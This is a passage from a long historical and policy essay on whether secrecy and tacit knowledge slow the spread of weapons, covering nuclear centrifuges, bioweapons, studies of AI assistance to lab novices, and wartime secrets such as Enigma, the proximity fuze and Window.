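Shariati (2008), in *Comment on "Learning to Build the Bomb"*, objected that no permanent line separates tacit from explicit knowledge. The Physics Today article had described a small precaution workers must take when assembling centrifuges, which many countries use to enrich uranium. Once the magazine printed that detail, anyone could read it. A government that relies on tacit knowledge as a barrier would therefore have to control what people write down as well as whom they train.

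This objection holds for only some tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, distinguishes expert judgement that someone could write down from muscle memory and from knowledge spread across a team. Publication removes the barrier where the knowledge had simply not been written down. It helps much less when a person has to train their hands or a government has to assemble a team.

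### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Officials were worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state would get the bomb next, and the laboratory wanted to test how far published knowledge could take a newcomer. Robert Selden joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Dobson and Selden finished in the spring of 1967, after about three person-years of work.

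The National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington, published newly declassified records of the project. According to the Archive, the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a "credible" weapon. James Frank, the veteran designer who edited the report, told the physicists that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly the size of the Hiroshima explosion.

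To avoid giving hints, the organisers let the physicists communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a surprised expression might have told them that they were on the right track. But the physicists could use the laboratory's computers, knew that a bomb was possible, and could read two decades of post-war publications. Asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. That is somewhat reassuring about terrorist groups, but much less so about governments, because most of them could hire three good physicists.

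The experiment is weaker evidence against MacKenzie and Spinardi than it seems, because it produced only a paper design. Nobody had to make the parts, which is the step where practised skill matters most. Frank himself told officials that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer. The project also estimated that producing plutonium would be the major expense, at about $60 million for the plants and $10 million a year to run them. The Manhattan Project had divided its spending in much the same way. Secrecy about the design therefore protected the cheapest part of a bomb programme, and by 1967 it no longer did so very well.

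### Classifying the gas centrifuge

The gas centrifuge is the best test of these barriers, because governments tried to keep it secret and many countries built it anyway. It is a fast-spinning machine that separates uranium-235 from the heavier, more common kind of uranium. The Manhattan Project gave up on centrifuges because its trial models kept breaking down. German and Austrian prisoners in the Soviet Union later solved the problem. One of them, Gernot Zippe, briefed American officials in 1957 after returning home. The United States then acquired the Soviet technology by hiring him to reproduce his work at the University of Virginia.

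American officials were alarmed by how small and cheap a centrifuge plant could be. In 1960 Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, reported that building a small secret plant "would not be too difficult". West Germany and the Netherlands were then developing centrifuges openly for commercial use. In 1960 and 1961 the United States persuaded both countries and Britain to classify further work, under what officials later called a gentlemen's agreement (Burr, 2015).

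Nobody involved expected much from the effort to keep centrifuge technology secret. British experts later argued that published research was already enough to build inefficient centrifuges that could make bomb material. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, thought that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying". The negotiations over secrecy leaked, and a front-page story in the *New York Times* in October 1960 helped alert the world that centrifuges were worth hiding. Officials had also seen that blocking a sale might only delay it. In 1954 the occupation authorities in West Germany had blocked the sale of three centrifuges to Brazil, but Brazil got them a few years later, by which time an American official considered them slightly obsolete.

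Union Carbide also estimated how much time secrecy would gain. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) gives the 1964 figures for how long a country would need to build a centrifuge plant. The examples of each type come from Union Carbide's earlier study.

| Type of country | Without knowledge of US work | With knowledge of US work |
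|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | could not do it | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

On these figures, keeping American work secret would have delayed an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by two. It could have determined whether a non-industrial country succeeded at all, though such a country would also have needed advisers and equipment that its suppliers could refuse. The estimates were rough, and four years earlier the same contractor had expected industrial countries to need five years and non-industrial ones about eight, with help. Union Carbide's own team of no more than fifteen people, drawing on the Soviet design that Zippe had brought, built and ran a set of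 linked centrifuges within fifteen months.

Secrecy failed in the mid-1970s, when the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge blueprints from a Dutch plant. Burr stresses that, besides espionage, Khan and his associates needed secret purchasing networks to buy dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses, from foreign suppliers. The United States and its allies could have done more to obstruct these purchases, but Cold War priorities made their effort half-hearted. Khan's organisation later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. The first deliveries to Iran were apparently of low quality, and experts dispute whether they gave Iran a meaningful head start.

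### Kemp's count

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the State Department on non-proliferation, examined the history of centrifuge programmes in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014). He concluded that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or export-controlled materials. He therefore disagreed with the view, suggested by the Khan affair, that a country must steal the technology or find a supplier.

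About two-thirds of enrichment programmes succeeded without outside help or with minimal resources, though accounts differ slightly on the count. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins says thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Jenkins is a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports 21 programmes, and fourteen countries that acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources.

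Kemp's explanation is that ordinary industry improved while the centrifuge stayed the same. The tools needed to make one were state of the art in the 1950s and became commonplace in the 1970s and 1980s. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said the remaining difficulty was knowing how to run a research and development programme. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at this. As one of Khan's customers, Libya had foreign help that thirteen or fourteen more successful countries did without.

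The count has two weaknesses as evidence against controls. It covers only countries that had centrifuge programmes, so it can't show how many others never started because the job looked too hard. It also measures the ability to build centrifuges, which is several steps short of a bomb. Italy and Sweden developed the technology on their own but went no further. Kemp did not want to abolish controls. He accepted that they hold back high-performance centrifuges and other routes to bomb material, and that they force states to spend time solving problems themselves. But he thought governments relied on controls too heavily and gave too little attention to why states want the bomb.

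### Time to notice and respond

Defenders of export controls can accept Kemp's history and still think the controls worked, because a delay also gives other governments time to find the programme and respond. Suppose a secret programme takes eight years and outsiders discover it after five. They then have three years to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack. An export control that adds two years of troubleshooting gives them five years, even though the country could eventually have succeeded without imports.

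Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit much of the success in limiting proliferation since the Cold War to two barriers. Bomb material was hard to get, and the plants that made it were large and visible enough for inspectors and spy satellites to find. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Civilian nuclear power may even help limit their spread. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* disputes the common fear that power reactors lead to weapons. It argues that a power programme draws outside attention, which makes other governments more likely to notice a parallel weapons programme and press the country to stop.

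The difficulty of building a weapon gives other governments time to respond only if they detect the programme before it succeeds. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive nuclear weapons programme until 1991, after which the IAEA obtained broader inspection rights in countries that agreed to them. Iran's centrifuge programme had been under way for more than fifteen years when outsiders revealed it in August 2002, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Iran had still not built a bomb, so other governments had time for two decades of sanctions and negotiations, and for the Israeli and American airstrikes of 2025. A more capable country that hid a small plant equally well might have built a bomb before anyone noticed.

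Jenkins counted only nine members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining. He wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had given it up voluntarily or under persuasion, well short of a weapon. That count can't include North Korea, which joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Controls and inspections probably slowed many states, but we can't tell from this record how many they stopped. Kemp thinks most capable states simply valued their ties with the United States and other countries more than a bomb.

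### Biological weapons and stealth aircraft

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists for *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) and found that biological weapons programmes rarely achieved what their governments expected, however much they spent. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for decades. Scarce material can't explain such failures, because microbes reproduce and much of the equipment is also used in ordinary industry. Living organisms behave unpredictably and are sensitive to how people handle them, so a written procedure that works for one team may fail for another.

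She blamed organisation more than science. A programme builds up skill when its teams stay together, share their failures and work closely with the people who will take over the next stage. Managers of covert programmes instead split up the work and restrict who may talk to whom. Hiding a biological programme from inspectors therefore makes it less effective, so inspection has a benefit even when inspectors find nothing.

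Jia and colleagues think people have taken too much comfort from such findings. They distinguish expert judgement, which takes years to acquire, from basic laboratory skills, which a novice can learn in days to months, and argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. Both views can be right, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied mainly programmes that wanted reliable military weapons. A small group that would settle for much less needs less skill, so her evidence from large state programmes is a poor guide to its chances.

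Combat aircraft have become harder to copy over time. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli compared Germany's response to British battleships before 1914 with China's effort to match American stealth fighters. Germany was building its own *Dreadnought*-type ships within a few years. China struggled despite large-scale cyber-espionage, and its first J-20 stealth fighters flew with Russian engines. The Gillis argue that copying has become harder because weapons have become vastly more complex. Plans for a modern fighter are useful only to a country that already has specialised suppliers, test facilities and engineers who have worked on similar aircraft, and such a country needs the plans less.

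This is consistent with Kemp's finding, because Kemp's countries were copying centrifuges whose design had hardly changed since the 1960s, and an old centrifuge makes bomb material perfectly well. A fighter has to beat the other side's current fighters, so China was trying to match aircraft that kept improving. Know-how is therefore a lasting barrier to matching the best current weapons, but the barrier shrinks where an old design is dangerous enough. AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are an exception to the Gillis' argument, because a thief with suitable computers can run the copy at once.

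### Does AI lower these barriers?

A chatbot that can answer questions at every step might replace the experienced colleague whom a novice lacks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI models help beginners in a real laboratory.

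The study's 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little laboratory experience and were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received only safety and AI training. Three of the tasks together used a harmless virus to imitate the work of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

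Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records had expected both groups to do better and AI to help much more. They predicted 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without, according to a survey described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues.

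So few people finished that, by Hong and colleagues' calculation, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. People with AI got further on average, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, though chance could explain that difference. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if much of the difficulty lay in skills that are easier to show than to describe.

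A later reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the failure to the AI models. It looked at one of the core tasks, in which participants had to plan a procedure on a computer before carrying it out. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 succeeded, so poor manual skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But the laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 12 out of 29, or 41 percent, about twice what the original count suggested. The models had often given wrong advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes.

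AI already helps novices much more when the whole task is on a computer. Early studies found little benefit even there. In a trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants, cited in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), any improvement was at most mild. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with newer models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models working alone were often more accurate than the novices using them.

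These studies do not yet show how well a beginner with a late-2026 model would do in a laboratory. The 2025 result is out of date as an estimate of what AI can do, and better advice should raise the success rate by some amount. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small comparison of two models that covered only planning and found no statistically significant difference. The company's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

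Automation could also reduce the skill a user needs. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and dealt with some breakdowns, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, without living cells. The person making the request needs less skill because the people who run the laboratory supply it. Those people could also refuse a dangerous request if they can recognise it.

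For nuclear weapons, Allison and Herzog expect AI to replace some of the experts a programme needs and to help it hide, which would shorten B and lengthen T. They also cite Alexander Montgomery, who is more sceptical and suggests that states may struggle to bring AI into their nuclear programmes, as weak institutions struggled with earlier technology. Libya's failure supports his view, although an AI adviser is easier to adopt than a centrifuge plant. Even a state that uses AI well has to obtain uranium and build and run a plant, and inspectors can look for both.

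## Secrets that held, and what they cost the side that kept them

The design of the atomic bomb reached Moscow before the bombing of Hiroshima, but several other military secrets lasted about as long as their owners needed them to. Britain hid that it was reading German messages, Japan hid an exceptionally good torpedo, and the United States hid a new kind of shell fuze and, forty years later, an aircraft that radar could barely detect. Secrecy also hurt these countries' own forces. Commanders left some weapons unused for fear of revealing them, and sent others to war with faults that few people had been in a position to notice.

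### Four secrets that lasted

German forces enciphered much of their radio traffic with a machine called Enigma. From 1940 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, building on earlier Polish work, read a large part of it. Germany could easily have shut them out if it had known. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to its U-boats' machines as a precaution, and Bletchley could not read the U-boat messages for about ten months. Yet Germany went on trusting Enigma until it surrendered. Parts of the story appeared in Polish and French books in 1967 and 1973, but most British readers first learned of it in 1974, from a memoir by the former intelligence officer Frederick Winterbotham.

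Japan began work in 1922 on a torpedo that burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of air, which gave it more speed or range. According to Brodie, the Americans did not know about it until well into the war. In the night battles of 1942 they blamed some of its hits on mines or submarines, because they knew of no surface ship that could fire a torpedo from so far away. They recovered an intact one in early 1943.

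The proximity fuze was a small radio set in the nose of a shell. It detected radio waves reflected from a nearby aircraft and set off the charge, so gunners no longer had to guess when the shell would arrive. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) dates the fuze's first combat success to 5 January 1943, when the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese bomber. Germany neither copied nor jammed the fuze during the war. According to NIST's *Radio Proximity Fuzes*, the US government kept its technical history of these fuzes secret until 1960.

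The F-117 was an attack aircraft shaped to scatter radar waves away from the receiver. It first flew in 1981, but the Air Force did not admit it existed until November 1988. The theory behind such shapes was never secret. *What America Learned About Democracy When It Gained Stealth* (Collier, 2026) describes how Northrop engineers found it in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work in translated Soviet journals. The company's first studies were unclassified too, and the Air Force made them available to Northrop's competitor Lockheed, which later built the F-117. The Pentagon classified the subject in 1977. In 1980 Secretary of Defense Harold Brown announced that the United States was developing stealth aircraft. After that the main secrets were the F-117's shape, how many had been built, and the fact that it was flying.

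### Why they held

These secrets held even though many people worked on the projects. Bletchley had about 10,000 staff at its peak. Even at the lowest of Grimes's leak rates, a group of that size would have had only about a 30 percent chance of keeping a secret for thirty years. Howeth counts 87 contractors making parts for the proximity fuze by the end of 1944. Most of the people involved in this work and at Bletchley knew only their own task, as in the Manhattan Project.

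Soviet spies still obtained both secrets. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley, passed decrypted messages to the Soviet Union, and in December 1944 Julius Rosenberg gave a Soviet intelligence officer a complete proximity fuze. The Soviet Union was an ally that soon became a rival, but at the time it was fighting Germany and had no reason to warn it, so both secrets stayed hidden from the enemy that would have acted on them.

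The best protection for all four secrets was that their owners could use them, or practise with them, without giving much away. Chlorine gas and the atomic bomb had no such protection. The British acted on an Enigma message only when the Germans could explain the result in some other way. Before attacking a supply convoy in the Mediterranean, for example, they would send out a reconnaissance aircraft for the convoy to notice. Brodie explains that the fuze was safe at sea because enemies almost never captured warships and nobody recovered shells that fell in the water. An airman who survived a near miss would think he had met ordinary shells with remarkably good timing. Torpedoes also usually exploded or sank. F-117 pilots trained at night from a remote base in Nevada, and did not fly in combat until December 1989, a year after the secret was out.

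Rivals' misjudgments also helped keep these secrets. German investigators reviewed Enigma's security several times but assumed that nobody could break the cipher in practice, and suspected traitors or better Allied radar. The American naval attaché in Tokyo reportedly sent home a description of the oxygen torpedo in 1940, but ordnance experts dismissed it as impossible. The Soviet military had Ufimtsev's theory first but, as Collier notes, showed no interest in applying it to aircraft.

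The F-117 is the exception, since from 1980 journalists, and presumably Soviet intelligence, knew there was something to look for. In 1986 an American company sold a popular plastic model of the supposed stealth fighter with smooth curves, but the real aircraft was made of flat panels. A rival who is looking hard can still fail if there is little to see. The owner of a secret can control how much it shows but not whether the other side is paying attention, so it is safer to rely on limited exposure.

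Restricting who may know something also makes it harder to use. In 1940 the British intercepted a German message that mentioned "knickebein" and "Kleve". According to an NSA account, neither the head of the British listening service nor anyone on his staff understood it. He arranged to show it to R. V. Jones, a scientist on the Air Staff who was investigating a German navigation beam called Knickebein. Jones saw that the message confirmed a transmitter at Kleve. He was one of the few people cleared to read such decrypts. If he had not been, the British would have broken the cipher without learning what the message meant.

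### Too secret to use

American gunners could not use the proximity fuze on land for most of the time they had it. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the American and British war effort, banned it wherever the enemy might recover an unexploded shell. The ban even covered warships shelling enemy-held coasts. Kevin Allen, writing for Warfare History Network, attributes the ban partly to US Army Air Forces leaders, who feared that Germany would capture the fuze and use it against their bombers.

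According to Howeth, American ships in 1943 fired about 9,100 five-inch anti-aircraft shells with the new fuze and 27,200 with ordinary time fuzes. The new fuze accounted for 51 percent of the hits on enemy planes, which made it about three times as effective per shell. The comparison is rough, since crews may have saved the new fuzes for the easier or the more dangerous targets. But even if the fuze had only doubled the effectiveness of German guns, they would have done great damage to the bomber fleets.

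The Chiefs relaxed the ban on using the proximity fuze over land in stages in 1944. In June, Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs at London. The Allies moved guns to the Channel coast, where the shells would fall into the sea. In the first week the defences destroyed 24 percent of the flying bombs they engaged, and in the last month 79 percent. New radar and gun-aiming equipment arrived at the same time, so the fuze explains only part of the improvement. That autumn, gunners used the fuze over land to defend the port of Antwerp. Artillery crews first fired it at ground troops in December 1944, in the Battle of the Bulge, where shells bursting above the ground made German foxholes far less safe. By then, Allied armies had fought through Sicily, much of Italy and France without it.

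Brodie thought the long delay was probably justified, given what Germany might have done to the bombers. Whether it was depends on how quickly Germany could have responded to a captured fuze. The Americans, with top priority and the world's largest electronics industry, had needed well over two years from the first research contracts to the first combat success. If Germany had needed as long, it could not have copied a fuze captured in Sicily in July 1943 until late 1945, too late to matter. The risk of copying was therefore already a weak reason for the ban by July 1943.

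Jamming was a better countermeasure. According to WW2DB, a history website, the American science chief Vannevar Bush asked a radar expert, Winfield Salisbury, to try to defeat the fuze. Within two weeks Salisbury had a jammer that set the shells off about 4,000 feet from the target instead of 40. In Brodie's terms, the fuze was a large development for anyone trying to copy it but a surprise device for anyone who only wanted to stop it. Bush kept Salisbury's result even more secret than the fuze because he thought the armed forces would refuse to use a weapon that was so easy to defeat.

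Britain and Germany each held back another device for fear that the other would copy it. The device, which the British called Window and the Germans called Düppel, consisted of strips of foil or metallised paper, cut to suit the enemy's radar, which an aircraft scattered to produce echoes like a bomber's. In *The Hinge of Fate*, Churchill recalled that he had suggested the idea to an air defence committee in 1937, prompted by his scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann. Nobody tested it until early 1942. The tests succeeded and bomber crews wanted it at once, but Fighter Command wanted to wait for an antidote because German bombers could blind British radar in the same way. On 22 June 1943 Churchill met the heads of Bomber and Fighter Commands and decided to use Window as soon as German imitation could no longer endanger the invasion of Sicily. In a passage reproduced in Spartacus Educational's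 *Metallised Strips*, Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, complained that he had urged its use for many months.

A German technician had proposed the same thing. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, had the papers impounded and forbade anyone to mention the subject. The Science Museum Group explains that both sides held back from using the strips because neither was sure the other knew about them. Göring's order probably hurt Germany, because engineers who could not mention the strips could hardly prepare radar operators to cope with them.

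Bomber Command first dropped Window over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. The figures below come partly from *The Bomber War* and *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After*, two chapters of the Government of Canada's official history of its air force.

| Bomber Command night operations, 1943 | Share of aircraft lost |
|---|---|
| Berlin, 27 and 29 March | 2.3 and 6.4 percent |
| All targets, April to June, monthly rates by bomber group | 3.2 to 7.1 percent |
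| Hamburg, 24 July, with Window for the first time | 1.5 percent |
| Berlin, 31 August and 3 September | 7.6 and 6.3 percent |
| All targets, early August to mid-November | 3.5 percent |

At Hamburg, German ground controllers could not tell real bombers from false ones on radar. Within weeks, German fighter pilots were using a method that did not depend on radar, which they called Wild Boar. They gathered over the burning target and attacked the bombers they could see against the fires, while other aircraft dropped flares from above to light the bombers up. By the end of August, Berlin was at least as dangerous for the bombers as it had been in March.

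Churchill's account, in which losses fell to nearly half for some months and never returned to their earlier level, is too favourable. The bomber groups had lost an average of just under 5 percent a month from April to June, so a rate of 3.5 percent was a drop of about a quarter, and losses were back at about 5 percent that winter in the raids on Berlin and other German cities. Still, the drop amounts to some 240 fewer bombers lost over the nearly 19,000 sorties between early August and mid-November. Other jamming methods and different targets contributed to that reduction.

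Harris's complaint implies that using Window earlier would have saved the crews who died in the spring, but the Germans would also have adapted earlier, so the safer months would mostly have come sooner. Still, the case for waiting had weakened by early 1943, because Window helps whichever side sends more bombers, and that was clearly Britain. Göring therefore had the better reason to keep it secret. When German bombers used their own version over Britain in the winter and spring of 1943–44, their force was too weak for it to make much difference.

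### Faults that secrecy hid

Secrecy delayed the use of Window, which worked, but it can also hide the faults of a device that works less well than its owner believes. Asdic, the British name for sonar, found submarines underwater by bouncing sound off them. Brodie wrote that its secrecy prevented any general discussion of its limitations, and the navy relied on it so heavily that it neglected to build destroyers and convoy escorts. Asdic could hardly detect a submarine on the surface. In 1940 U-boats attacked convoys on the surface at night, a tactic their commander, Karl Dönitz, had described in a book the year before. Tight budgets between the wars also limited the number of escorts, so secrecy was only partly to blame.

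The US Navy's Mark 14 torpedo is a clearer case. Its exploder was meant to sense a ship's magnetic field and go off under the keel, where the damage would be worst. The navy developed the exploder from the 1920s in such secrecy that most submarine crews heard of it only shortly before the war. The navy had carried out only two live test shots, in 1926, and one of them had failed. In combat many torpedoes went off too early or not at all. When captains complained, the Bureau of Ordnance, which had designed the exploder, blamed them. The torpedo also ran about ten feet too deep, and its backup firing pin tended to jam on a square hit, so each fault made the others harder to find. The navy did not have a reliable exploder until the autumn of 1943, nearly two years into the war.

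Secrecy was again only one cause. The expense of the torpedoes discouraged test firing, and the depth fault had nothing to do with secrecy. But the few people who knew about the device had designed it, and crews who did not know it existed could not report its failures.

The proximity fuze shows that secret weapons can be tested properly. In January 1942 its developers fired a batch from a naval gun, and 52 percent worked. They raised that to 70 percent, and in August the cruiser *Cleveland*, with a mostly inexperienced crew, destroyed three radio-controlled target planes with four shells. During production the navy flew samples across the country every day for checking. Bush's order to build a jammer came from the same habit of looking for weaknesses. The fuze's developers had far more money than the torpedo's developers, the urgency of war, and a new organisation with no earlier design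 to defend.

Secrecy can hide costs as well as faults. By Collier's account, only eight members of Congress knew about the stealth programmes at first. The larger programme was the B-2 bomber, and Senator John Glenn warned the Secretary of Defense that hiding its cost was eroding support for it in Congress. The Pentagon released some basic figures after the House Armed Services Committee asked for them in 1986, and Congress soon made reporting a legal requirement. The B-2 eventually cost $44.7 billion for 20 aircraft. Nobody can say how much a better-informed Congress would have saved, since a change in the required flying height forced a costly redesign in 1981 and cuts to the order raised the price of each aircraft. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division that built the F-117, defended secrecy for weapons but not as "a means to cover up mistakes".

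### Eleven thousand secret patents

Famous weapons are a poor guide to how much secrecy usually harms the side that keeps it, because historians remember the most striking failures. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, examined thousands of inventions. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep a patent application secret if publishing it might harm public safety or defence. The inventor received no patent while the order lasted and had no right of appeal. From 1941 anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison.

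By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 of these orders, on roughly one in 25 patent applications. At the height of the war it sealed between a quarter and a third of applications in the broad field that included radar. Officials could lift an order early only if all the reviewing agencies agreed, and one wartime document describes a natural tendency to "play it safe". After the war, the government lifted nearly all the orders together on 30 November 1945. Fewer than 800 remained, most of them on nuclear energy.

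Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so secret patents were likely to differ from ordinary ones whatever effect secrecy had. Gross therefore compared them with 13,131 patents that officials had formally considered for secrecy but did not make secret. He also used differences in how long inventions were kept secret. Because secrecy ended on the same date for all of them, an invention filed in 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one filed in the spring of 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. If secrecy holds back later inventors, it should have reduced follow-on invention more for the early filings, relative to open patents of the same year and type.

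Secrecy reduced follow-up work on inventions by firms without government research contracts. A secret patent from 1945 was nearly 15 percent more likely than one from 1940 to be cited by any later patent. Patents that officials had considered keeping secret but did not showed no such pattern. The missing citations were mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and the gap then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions but did not suppress the ideas permanently. Inventions by government contractors showed no detectable loss, perhaps because contractors could ask permission to share them with suppliers.

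The effect on firms lasted longer. Firms that had a large share of their wartime patent applications sealed were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference was still visible in 1960. Small firms without a government customer reacted most. Some may have continued to invent but kept the results secret, which patent records can't show. Gross thinks this less likely, because large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones. He also searched the product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for new technical terms from wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949.

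Gross tested whether the orders kept anything secret by tracking words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common in books or other patents than words from open ones. Then their use jumped, as expected if the orders had held them back. This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of public view, but much weaker evidence that they kept them from foreign governments, because espionage such as Rosenberg's delivery of a proximity fuze would not show up in published books.

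The study does not estimate the programme's economic cost or compare it with the military benefit. Its results suggest that losses were greatest among small firms without government contracts, and that each additional year of secrecy added to them. Reviewing secrecy orders every year, as American law has required since 1951, is an inexpensive way to reduce these losses.

### Does secrecy do more damage over time?

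Gross's firms had to keep secrets for a few years, but Kantrowitz (1989), a physicist who had run an industrial research laboratory, worried more about organisations that keep them permanently. He argued in *The Weapon of Openness* that an open society gains more from publishing its military research than its rivals gain from reading it, if the competition lasts long enough.

Kantrowitz argued that secrecy makes it harder for organisations to correct mistakes. He separated ordinary errors, which people can fix without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons to protect. An outsider can attack a cherished error in a journal if the science is open, but in a secret project the dispute stays inside the hierarchy, where the side with more influence tends to win. Secrecy also holds back new ideas, because an inventor whose superiors reject a proposal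 can't take it elsewhere. Kantrowitz also thought that officials gradually learn to use secrecy to hide failures and outmanoeuvre rivals, and that others copy them when they see it work.

Because these habits take time to spread, he accepted that secrecy can work well in an emergency, in a new organisation whose members have not yet picked them up. The two American weapons fit his view. An established peacetime bureau held on to a flawed exploder for the Mark 14, while a group founded in 1940 developed the fuze. Two cases cannot establish a rule, though, and the difference in money and urgency could explain much of the contrast.

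The main objection to the idea that secrecy steadily ruins an organisation's judgement is that long-lived secret organisations have not visibly decayed. By 1974 the NSA, then more than twenty years old, knew of a powerful method for attacking ciphers that academic researchers did not publish until about 1990. Lockheed's secretive aircraft division built the U-2 and SR-71 spy planes, then designed the F-117 when it was over thirty years old. These organisations' budgets may have made up for some decline, and their worst failures may still be secret, so their record probably looks better than it should. But Kantrowitz offered little evidence of decline over time beyond the general success of open societies, which also had more money and freer markets.

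The disagreement affects whether a secret programme needs an end date. If secrecy does about the same harm every year, a government can keep it up for as long as the yearly benefit is larger, but if the harm keeps growing, even a useful secret programme eventually does more harm than good. The evidence for roughly constant harm is better than the evidence for growing harm. The Mark 14 and Gross's patents show damage, but neither shows a secret organisation getting steadily worse.

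Kantrowitz's practical proposal does not depend on who is right. He wanted governments to keep particular designs secret and to pay for small open research programmes on the same subject, run by people with no access to the secrets. His example was cryptography, where Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, had objected that a few academic mathematicians might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz replied that if a handful of outsiders could find what those countries' secret services had missed, they could also find what the NSA had missed. An open programme would then give early warning, but it would give everyone else the same warning.

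### Lord Dundonald's smoke

Britain kept one weapon proposal secret for almost a century. In 1812 the naval officer Thomas Cochrane, later Lord Dundonald, proposed that the government use clouds of poisonous smoke to drive defenders out of fortresses. A committee of senior officers examined the plan, and the government neither used it nor published it. Cochrane agreed to keep silent, partly because he accepted that other countries could use the method against Britain. He offered it again in 1846 and during the Crimean War, when ministers seriously considered it for the siege of Sevastopol. The details became public in 1908 in a former war minister's published papers.

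Germany released chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915. It did not need the 1908 book for the idea, though some people later suspected that the book was the source. Guarding Dundonald's papers could not stop others from thinking of gas weapons independently. The chemist Lyon Playfair had separately proposed poison shells during the Crimean War, and in 1899 governments meeting at The Hague had thought gas weapons likely enough to ban them. By 1915 Germany also had a chemical industry that produced large amounts of chlorine.

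Secrecy did keep his particular plan out of use for 96 years. During that time Britain built no defence against it, because hardly anyone knew of the threat, and the troops at Ypres had no gas masks.

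## Defences that worked against a known weapon

Soldiers at Ypres began protecting themselves almost immediately after the first chlorine cloud, on 22 April 1915, by holding wet cloths over their mouths. The British army soon issued cotton pads soaked in a neutralising solution, and by early July it had supplied its troops with treated flannel hoods fitted with a window. Any clothing factory could sew these hoods. Brodie noted that armies also countered chlorine by retaliating, but retaliation did not protect soldiers already in the cloud.

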